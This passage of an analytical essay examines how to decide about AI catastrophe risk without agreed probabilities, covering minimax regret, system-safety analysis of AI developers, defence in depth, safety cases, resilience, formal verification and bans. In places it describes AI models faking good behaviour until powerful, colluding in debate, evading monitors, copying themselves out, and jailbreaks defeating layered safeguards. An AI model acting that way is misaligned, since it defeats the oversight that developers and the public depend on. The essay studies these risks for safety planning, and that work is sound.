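
The choice of convention doubles the probability. In an extreme case such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], where an expert has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, Lohn's formula gives a probability of 1.

Doubts about an expert raise the same problem. Lohn suggests that an analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable should change [0.2, 0.8, 0] to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. His formula still gives a probability of 20%, so distrusting the expert makes no difference to the estimate. If the analyst instead splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability rises to 41%, so distrusting an expert who thinks catastrophe unlikely roughly doubles the estimated risk.

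A policymaker could avoid these problems by not converting the triplet to a single probability. But in the triplet with 99.6% ignorance, catastrophe has a plausibility of 0.997 and its absence 0.999, which gives the policymaker no reason to prefer one policy to another. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy. That would be a mistake if the figures were the only reason for it, because any danger that nobody has studied has a plausibility close to 1, and a funder who ranked dangers by plausibility would put the least-studied ones first.

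Lohn concedes that experts who give a triplet still have to quantify what they don't know, and he advises policymakers to be as sceptical of the result as of a probability. It is hard to see how an expert could tell whether her ignorance is 0.5 or 0.998, yet the reinterpretation of the sceptics and the concerned group depends on that difference. Lohn thinks triplets could be less accurate than probabilities, because forecasters have had less practice with them, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than her claim. When he wrote, he knew of nobody who had tried them on AI risk.

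He adds that accuracy isn't the main aim, and the proposal is stronger as a way to communicate uncertainty. A minister who hears "25%, but I have almost no evidence" knows more than one who hears "25%". The two extra questions take little effort to ask, and the answers are useful even if no one multiplies them together.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Even with a better description of what isn't known, the minister still has to make a decision. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe robust decision making, a method they developed for this at RAND, an American research institute. They designed it for deep uncertainty, which they define as when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or which model connects actions to results.

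In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas they usually predict the future first and then choose the best plan for it. The people affected agree on their goals and options, and analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions. They then work out which combinations of assumptions make it fail, improve the plan and test it again.

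RAND used the method in 2007 with a water agency in southern California, whose 25-year plan had ignored climate change. The plan went badly over budget in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. This happened only when three conditions coincided: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and the effects on imported water were unexpectedly large. Taking the same first steps but reviewing and adjusting the plan every five years cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, the exercise won support even from ratepayers who doubted that the climate was changing.

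Another case concerned a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The US Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had predicted that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the result depended most on the likelihood of an attack costing more than $40 billion and on how much Congress would pay uninsured victims. Both agencies had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing. The guarantee saved money at almost any other level of payment, and Congress renewed it.

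These are good results, though they were reported by the people who invented the method. They also depend on probabilities more than they appear to. The insurance study started from a risk firm's estimate of how likely an attack was, and then varied it. A plan that fails in 25 futures is safer than one that fails in 120 only if those 25 aren't much more likely than the others, so anyone who chooses by counting failures is implicitly weighting the futures.

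Lempert and colleagues ask what people would have to believe in order to prefer one option to another. Break-even analysis answers that question with a single number. In an invented case, a safeguard costs 1 and halves the chance of a loss of 1,000. If the chance of the loss is p, the safeguard saves 500p on average, so it is worth buying when

500p > 1, or p > 0.002

People only have to agree that p is above 0.2%, which they can do even if they disagree about whether it is 1% or 25%. A forum post on AI risk, *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, recommends working out such thresholds before estimating anything. Shulman and Thornley similarly argued that their package needs to remove only a small amount of risk to pay for itself. But the method can't settle the decision when people's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

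### Minimax regret

Suppose that estimates in the same invented case run from 0.001 to 0.25. One way to choose is to compare regrets. The regret of an action is the difference between its result and the best result that any available action could have achieved in the same circumstances. In the notation of *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), if w(c, s) is the value of action c when the true state of the world is s, then

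regret of c in s = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)

where d ranges over all the available actions. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| True chance of the loss | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Regret of refusing | Regret of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 126 | 124 | 0 |

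Someone who adopts the safeguard can waste at most 0.5, while someone who refuses it can forgo 124, so minimax regret favours adopting it.

The result depends heavily on the highest estimate, 0.25. If that estimate is u, the largest regret from refusing is 500u − 1, which is more than 0.5 only when u is above 0.003. A committee whose highest estimate is 0.0025 won't buy the safeguard, but a committee with one expert at 0.25 will, whether that expert is one of two members or one of a hundred.

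This is because, with two options and a safeguard like this one, minimax regret gives the same answer as calculating the expected value with the midpoint of the range. Here the midpoint is 0.1255, far above the threshold of 0.002. Using the rule therefore still means choosing a probability, but the argument is about which extreme estimates to take seriously rather than which estimate is best.

Minimax regret differs from maximin, the rule Tokson recommends for AI, which picks the option with the best worst case. The two rules agree about the cheap safeguard but not about an expensive one. If the safeguard costs 100, the worst case is 225 with it and 250 without it, so maximin favours buying it. But if the true chance is 0.001, buying turns out 99.5 worse than refusing, while refusing is never more than 25 worse than buying. Minimax regret therefore favours refusing. This is why *Modeling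 Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which is about climate economics, calls maximin often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

Sunstein has similar worries about maximin. In an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Knightian uncertainty*, he warns against eliminating the worst case if doing so is very costly or risky, gives up large benefits, or creates new uncertain risks. These objections could all apply to a ban on advanced AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 legal paper, uses Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to argue that governments may regulate AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. The positions are compatible because inexpensive precautions avoid most of the objections.

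### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

Climate researchers already use minimax regret with detailed models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes how to find the best policy for each of many possible states of the world, calculate how much worse each policy does in the other states than the best policy for that state, and pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret. As the title indicates, this favours faster emissions cuts.

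AI policy has nothing comparable. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests building an open model that could generate tens of thousands of AI scenarios for think tanks to test their policies against. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and worried that most think tanks wouldn't have time to use the model. The larger obstacle is probably that nobody has an accepted model of how AI progress, company behaviour and regulation affect one another, whereas the water agency's analysts knew how rain, groundwater and demand interact.

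The scenario models of cyberattacks would be a better place to start. An analyst could run Murray and colleagues' ransomware model across its whole range of assumptions and look for a defence that is worth its cost under nearly all of them. This would be a more modest use of the model's results than predicting yearly losses, and closer to what the evidence can support.

Most proposals for AI aim for robustness without using simulations. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends governments that can act early and on a large scale, rules that respond quickly as conditions change, and risk thresholds that suit complex systems. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their ability to act later. They favour policies that reduce risk without noticeably slowing innovation.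 Like the water agency's five-yearly reviews, this approach keeps options open, but it relies on a government noticing the danger in time. The water agency had years to respond to a drought, but a government could have less warning of danger from AI because a developer may keep its latest results secret for months.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this approach most directly. Mengesha argues that AI companies and governments that can't agree on probabilities can still tell one another what they would do if something went wrong. His proposed Scenario Response Registry would contain a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself. Companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a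 response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and firms that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

None of this requires a probability of catastrophe, and it would be useful to know before a crisis that two companies are each relying on the other to act. But preparing for every scenario would cost too much, so somebody has to decide which are plausible enough to include. Mengesha gives that job to an independent technical panel with rotating members. The panel would have much the same power over the registry as whoever sets the upper end of the range has over minimax regret.

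## The case for safeguards that do not depend on a risk estimate

A panel that decides which scenarios are plausible is still judging likelihood, however roughly. Many safety engineers prefer to start by asking what could go wrong and what would stop it. A theatre has fire exits because the audience would need them in a fire, and the owner installs them without first estimating the likelihood of one. Similarly, an AI developer could require that its staff be able to shut down every system they run, whether the chance of losing control is 1% or one in a million.

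The main argument for safeguards that do not depend on a risk estimate is that a wrong estimate can leave people without a safeguard they turn out to need. A developer that puts the chance of losing control at one in a million might not bother with a shutdown procedure. If the true chance is 1%, it has no protection against a danger ten thousand times more likely than it thought. A rule that every system must have an off switch avoids this problem because it applies whatever the developer's estimate.

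### System safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that accidents often happen when no part has broken. She traces them to inadequate control over how a system's parts interact, and she counts people, software and company rules as parts. Suppose a monitor checks an AI agent's work and is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, but the agent can delete a database in two minutes. The database could be lost even though the monitor worked as designed. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the parts would miss this danger.

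Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems, and set it out in a 2018 handbook with John Thomas. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA to an AI developer that lets an agent write code for the company's own systems. They modelled a generic company, based on what real developers have published. They decided against SaferAI's scenario-based method, partly because there is no standard way to break loss of control into steps.

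The analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes that the people responsible consider unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including theft of the company's secrets and loss of human control over its code. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss under bad conditions. Carlucci and colleagues list eight, including safeguards that no longer match what the model can do. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. In this case, the safeguards must keep up with the model, and if they fall behind, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

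The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Here a safety team, the software engineers and the AI agent all have some control, and the company's code is at the bottom. For each order in the diagram, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. Nobody may give the order, or somebody may give it when they shouldn't, at the wrong time, or for too long or too short a time. For example, the safety team's order to shut down an agent is useless if it arrives after the agent has done the damage.

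The last step is to look for causes. The safety team might see the danger but have to wait for approval, in which case the company could let whoever is on duty shut down an agent. Or the warning might be stuck in a queue, in which case the company could make the agent wait for the monitor before doing anything irreversible. The company doesn't need to know how often agents misbehave to make either change.

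This is an advantage over a five-step multiplication of guesses, because the analysis identifies defects that people can fix. Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to check AI developers' published rules for gaps. They found a named role with authority to widen a model's deployment, but none with authority to narrow it. Such a role may exist inside the companies, but outsiders now know what to ask for.

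STPA is much less helpful for deciding which defect to repair first. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They also leave the ranking of their findings to someone inside a developer who can see its incident records, because they lack the data on severity and likelihood that established industries use. A company with a small safety team could therefore finish the analysis with a long list of findings and not know which to address first.

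Carlucci and colleagues used a third method to study how safeguards that work as designed can weaken over time. Staff who want to work faster grant exceptions to the rules, switch off alerts that have never caught anything, and don't add reviewers as the amount of code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but together they weaken every safeguard at once.

### Defence in depth

That kind of drift is especially dangerous for a company that relies on defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that no single failure leads to disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. None of them works every time, but together they prevent many infections. A threat gets through only when every safeguard fails to stop it.

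Suppose that an AI company has three layers of protection against dangerous requests, and each misses 10% of them. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Several mediocre safeguards can together protect as well as one very good one, which is useful because nobody knows how to build a perfect safeguard for AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in 10 billion times. If they always failed in the same circumstances, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

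Real safeguards fall between these extremes. Suppose that some requests use a trick that none of the three layers can recognise, and that this shared cause defeats all of them 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases they fail independently, as before:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 2.1%

When three layers of safeguards share a blind spot, about 21 times as many threats get through as when the layers fail independently. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would lower the share of threats that get through only to 2.01%, even if it caught 90% of everything else. A layer without that blind spot would cut it to about 1%, even if it missed half of all threats. So a company choosing its next safeguard should give more weight to whether it shares the existing layers' blind spot than to how many threats it misses overall.

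There is good reason to expect safeguards to fail for shared reasons. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The defences failed together on more attacks than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that companies could make shared failures more likely by using similar AI models to write software, review it and test it for weaknesses, since the models would miss the same flaws. It also reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

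Dung and Mai examined whether seven techniques for making an AI system act as its developers intend could fail for the same reasons, checking each one against seven conditions that might defeat it. Three cheap techniques had nearly the same weaknesses: training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour.

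Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining two other techniques. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. They conclude that at least one of the two should work under six of the seven conditions, but they consider the conditions one at a time. Early deception could defeat representation engineering and secret cooperation between the debaters could defeat debate, and a model capable of one might well be capable of the other. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it seems more useful for choosing what to research than for showing that any combination is safe.

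A company can add varied safeguards without estimating the danger, but it can't tell how much protection they provide without knowing how often they fail together. In the example, almost all the remaining risk came from the 2%, which would be the hardest number to measure. The number of attempts matters too. Even if only 0.1% of attacks get through, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

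### Safety cases

A company can try to show that its safeguards are good enough by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Developers are supposed to start writing a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system.

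A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one whose main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it. One is that the system wouldn't give meaningful help with conventional attacks, which the developer can test. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack, which nobody can test directly because nobody knows what those attacks would look like. The case therefore relies on a further claim that the developer would detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days, and this claim needs evidence that the monitoring is quick enough.

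Anyone who disagrees with the developer's safety argument can challenge a particular claim in it, and the developer has to answer. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. The reviewers could see that this needed fixing without knowing how likely it was. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that engineers usually list the hazards before arguing that they have dealt with each one. A good argument can therefore still leave people in danger if the list is wrong.

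Small doubts also add up quickly. If the conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the conclusion is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 40% chance that the argument is wrong doesn't mean a 40% chance of disaster. But few people would board an aircraft if the argument for its safety were that likely to be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found that even a seven-component fragment of their safety case needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. They doubt that developers can achieve this for claims about future events.

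The 60% figure assumes that the claims are independent. A more cautious rule, the "sum of doubts", adds up the ten 5% doubts and gives a confidence of at least 50%, however the claims are related. If the claims are all true or all false together, confidence is 95%. Dependence therefore helps a safety case, which needs every claim to hold, but hurts defence in depth, which needs only one layer to hold. A developer can also look for a separate argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

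Some engineers avoid these probabilities by counting doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of doubts the developer has resolved out of the total that reviewers have raised. But doubts aren't equally serious. A developer that resolves 19 minor doubts but leaves a fatal one unresolved scores 19 out of 20, and a developer that faced a lazy review might score 3 out of 3.

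A safety case needs numbers if its conclusion contains one. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that developers in fields such as aviation and medical devices have to show that their products stay within a regulator's risk threshold, which requires an estimate. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes the method that Barrett and colleagues used, calls such cases "explicit". Confidence in the case then reflects how unsure the developer is about the number in the claim.

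A company also needs estimates again if it wants to go ahead despite remaining doubts, because someone has to judge how likely each doubt is to matter and how much harm would follow. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is hard for new kinds of cyberattack. The developer relied on monitoring because it couldn't foresee the attacks, and for the same reason it can't estimate the harm from one that the monitoring misses. One response they suggest is to rely more on resilience.

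### Resilience

Resilience is the ability of a society or system to absorb harm, recover and adapt. A hospital with good backups can restore its records after an attack, even one that nobody foresaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as another layer of defence, outside the developer's control, with measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks.

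Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the most ambitious argument for resilience, which it treats as the main defence against AI catastrophe. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Failures also slow the adoption of AI by making organisations careful about where they use it. For example, one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

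Slow adoption would give society time to prepare, but criminals can use a new model without making the changes that slow businesses down, such as redesigning a factory. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and base their argument about misuse on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They think defenders can do well, because software companies already use powerful automated tools to find flaws in their own products. But they don't expect the change to be smooth, and recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down major shopping sites.

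*AI as Normal Technology* divides resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to be more transparent. The third covers early warning systems, defences against known dangers and legal protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor call these three groups "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens with AI. The fourth group, the riskier one mentioned earlier, makes AI widely available to defenders through competition and open models.

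Many resilience measures can be justified without a precise risk estimate. In a hypothetical case, a hospital can spend $1 million a year on backups that reduce the damage from a cyberattack from $20 million to $5 million. The backups save $15 million per attack, so they are worth buying if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. If ordinary criminals already create a 10% chance, the hospital should buy them whether AI adds nothing or raises the chance to 30%. The 10% is also an estimate, but hospitals have records of ordinary attacks to base it on.

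The argument gets weaker as the measures get more expensive, because a government can regret even a "no regret" policy if the money would have done more good elsewhere. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a three-step cycle that starts with identifying, forecasting and assessing risks, then moves to choosing responses, and then to carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Measuring is difficult too. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with particular shocks, but somebody has to decide which shocks to include.

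There is also little evidence so far about how well resilience works for AI. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls current efforts uneven and largely untested. Narayanan and Kapoor blame politics for part of the neglect, because resilience requires legislators, agencies and many private organisations to act together, while a president can restrict AI companies with a single order.

The most serious objection is that a society can't recover from an irreversible loss. Backups don't help if everyone is dead or if an AI system has permanently taken power. Some of the measures can still help by preventing the harm. For example, a company that screens DNA orders might stop a pathogen from being made. But these measures have to succeed the first time.

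Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could threaten anyone's survival. This is a good answer to fears about systems that misbehave openly, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers will get better at detecting it. They may be right, but then safety depends on detecting deception in time, and resilience can't make up for a failure to do so.

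### Ranking hazards without probabilities

All four strategies can produce more work than anyone can pay for. The foundation with $100 million might have to decide what to fund first among eight hazards from an STPA study, several possible layers of defence, a safety case with many unresolved doubts and every hospital in the country.

One suggestion is to stop ranking hazards and look for weaknesses that make many disasters worse. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk to an effective altruist conference, illustrates this with a peanut allergy. The peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Someone who treats the allergy doesn't have to predict where the next peanut will come from. The talk also favours caution about entering unknown territory, but when every option is dangerous, this has the same problem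 as maximin.

A defender of safeguards without estimates can reply that the foundation could rank hazards by how severe they are, whether people could reverse the damage, how much a safeguard would cost and how well it would control the hazard, instead of by probability. This will often work. For example, a hazard that could kill a million people deserves attention before one that could disrupt online shopping for a day, if the safeguards cost the same and the first hazard isn't far less likely.

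A case with invented numbers shows why the last condition is essential. An AI system controls the gates of a dam, and opening them all at once would drown a million people. Another AI system dispatches ambulances, and a fault in it could kill 2,000 people. For each system, a $10 million manual override would eliminate the danger. The dam already has several separate mechanical locks that prevent the gates from opening together, while the ambulance software has failed in tests.

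| | Dam | Ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Reversible? | No | No |
| Cost of the safeguard | $10 million | $10 million |
| Effect of the safeguard | Removes the danger | Removes the danger |
| Chance in the next ten years | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |
| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 200 |

The dam ranks first on the first four rows because it is worse on severity and equal on the rest. But the override for the ambulances would save 2,000 times as many lives on average, so a foundation that can afford only one override will choose the wrong one if it ignores the fifth row.

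The defender could object that the dam should score better on controllability because of its locks. That would correct the order, but only because the locks make a flood unlikely, so the foundation would be implicitly using a probability. The foundation could also drop implausible hazards before ranking the rest, but that also requires judging likelihood.

Still, the foundation doesn't need the figure of 1 in 10 million. If it accepts the estimate of 1 in 10 for the ambulances, the dam should come first only if the chance of a flood is above 1 in 5,000. An engineer who has inspected the locks may be able to rule out a chance that high even if they can't say what the chance is.

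## Whether AI catastrophe can be prevented for good or only made less likely

Some people conclude that AI safety work should rule out a catastrophe for good, not just make one less likely, because nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. An engineer can accept a small chance that a dam will flood a valley, because people elsewhere would survive and build safer dams.

### How risk adds up

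Their other argument is arithmetical. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and never changes. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and it approaches 100% as the centuries pass. A safeguard that halves the yearly risk and does nothing more only lowers the figure for the century to 39%.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of experts' arguments about AI risk, contrasts two computer scientists' views on whether catastrophe can be prevented for good. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks it would be like writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, then keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. Yann LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it step by step. He expects developers to improve AI's guardrails the same way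 while AI gradually becomes more capable.

LeCun's comparison works only if the early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to the later ones to teach something. But Yampolskiy is asking for more than the arithmetic requires. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. Even if they go on forever, they add up to only

0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10%

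The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is slightly lower, about 9.5%, because extinction can happen only once. Humanity therefore has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero.

The chance of an eventual catastrophe depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If the risk drops by a tenth each decade instead of each year, that chance is about 63%. If it drops by a tenth each year but stops falling at 0.1% a year, every later period of a thousand years carries a 63% chance of catastrophe. So the risk has to keep falling, and fairly quickly. This is a weaker requirement than zero risk, but no single safeguard can meet it by cutting the risk once.

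### Proving that a system is safe

One way to aim for more than gradual improvement is to prove mathematically that an AI system won't cause harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a family of methods for doing this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They think testing can't provide enough assurance, because testers can miss a serious flaw and a deceptive system might recognise the test. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

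Their approach has three parts. In one of their examples, an AI system designs DNA sequences for a laboratory machine to make. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the risk that someone could use a sequence to make a pathogen. The *world model* describes how the AI's output affects the world, in this case how molecular structures cause disease. The *verifier* checks whether each design meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct, and produces a certificate that others can check. The machine makes only the designs that pass.

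With this arrangement, nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it came up with the design. A proof may be very hard to find, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

A system can be "guaranteed" safe and still have some chance of causing harm. A verifier can sometimes prove that a system will never break its specification, but it may only be able to prove that the probability is below some number. Dalrymple and colleagues count both as guarantees, and they want the public to help decide how much risk the specification allows. The result can therefore be a risk estimate, but it is very different from p(doom) because it follows from written assumptions that a regulator can dispute. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that engineers with a better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade,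 though some bridges still collapse.

### Whether the proof covers the world

The main objection is that a proof about a model of the world applies to the real world only if the model is accurate. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave Dalrymple and colleagues feedback on their paper, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that they have replaced the original problem with the problem of showing that their world model is accurate. He would rather they worked out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, doubts that anyone can build a good enough model, because biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules to put into one, and researchers couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough even with such rules.

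A commenter on Dickson's article gives an example from software, where the rules are at least exact. A programmer can prove that her program will never run two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that a series of ordinary requests from the program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's server, she would need a description of every other system the program might affect, including its bugs. The same kind of proof for a piece of DNA would need a comparable description of the human body.

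Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. First, they say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee gets weaker where knowledge is poor, and that it can allow for every way a person might plausibly behave without predicting which one they will choose. Second, they argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models are too. Third, they say that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down.

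The last reply seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer a proof to an informal argument with the same assumptions. The second reply is much weaker, because an AI could cause a disaster with an accurate model of just one plan, while the verifier needs an accurate model of everything the AI might do.

The reply about uncertainty runs into the arithmetic of accumulating risk. If the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

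(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then about 92% for a day, 55% for a week and practically zero for a year. The system may well be much safer, but the proof no longer shows it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a backup if they appear. This would help, but even if the approval is renewed every day, the daily risks add up unless the world model keeps getting more accurate.

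Some supporters of formal proof have more modest aims. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He said he was focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by another supporter, rejects trying to verify the neural network itself because the proofs would take too many resources. It treats verified software as one layer of defence among several. A proof can show that the code matches its specification, but an attacker can still exploit a mistake in the specification or a physical weakness in the computer.

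### What researchers have built so far

The evidence is best for small pieces of software. In HACMS, an American military research programme, engineers built components with mathematical proofs of correctness. These withstood sustained attacks when testers tried to break them on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that this shows the method can work, but that the effort needed has risen steeply with the size of the system.

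World models for open-ended AI systems are much further behind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes them in its research agenda but describes them as still challenging to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports early progress, such as models that an agent learns from experience and whose error can be measured, but presents the full combination of learning and proof as a vision. Even an accurate model wouldn't be enough, because errors in a system's observations, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*.

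Ammann runs the largest attempt to put the idea into practice, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA intended to give one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning for this.

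ARIA cancelled that grant in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. The money went to software tools that help AI agents write proofs and help people check them. The programme also dropped the gatekeeper as a near-term goal in its new thesis of May 2026, because Ammann considers timely international agreement on it less likely. She now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure.

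None of this shows that guarantees are impossible, and faster AI progress could make proofs much easier to produce. But the programme that set out to guarantee that powerful AI would be safe now mostly works on limiting the damage that other people's AI can do, because it had too little time and political agreement.

### Banning the dangerous system

The other way to prevent catastrophe for good is not to build the system at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't choose what a trained system ends up wanting. They expect a superintelligent AI to want strange things that leave no room for people, and to be able to get them. In their view, developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but those methods must work the first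 time on a system strong enough to do so. The book proposes a treaty that would put advanced chips under international monitoring, forbid research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build, and let states destroy illegal data centres as a last resort.

Other campaigners want narrower bans, or "red lines". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Suggested bans would stop AI from controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission. Supporters argue that governments have to set limits before a disaster because some disasters can't be undone. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines are precedents. Jackson and colleagues explain that these treaties treat some risks as intolerable, so states must prohibit them rather than merely manage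 them.

A ban on superintelligence would be harder to enforce than a ban on landmines. A secret project would need chips that also have ordinary uses, and it would need fewer of them as methods improved. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that recent progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Supporters of a ban can reply that only a few companies make the most advanced chips and that large data centres are hard to hide. These limits would make cheating slow and expensive for a while, but not impossible. Enforcing the ban by threatening to bomb data centres would also create a risk of war.

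Defining what to ban is also hard. Regulators have to stop a superintelligence before it exists, so they have to restrict something else, such as computing power. A limit strict enough to be safe will stop a lot of harmless research, and a looser one will let through more dangerous systems as methods improve. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch is much clearer, but it prevents only one kind of catastrophe.

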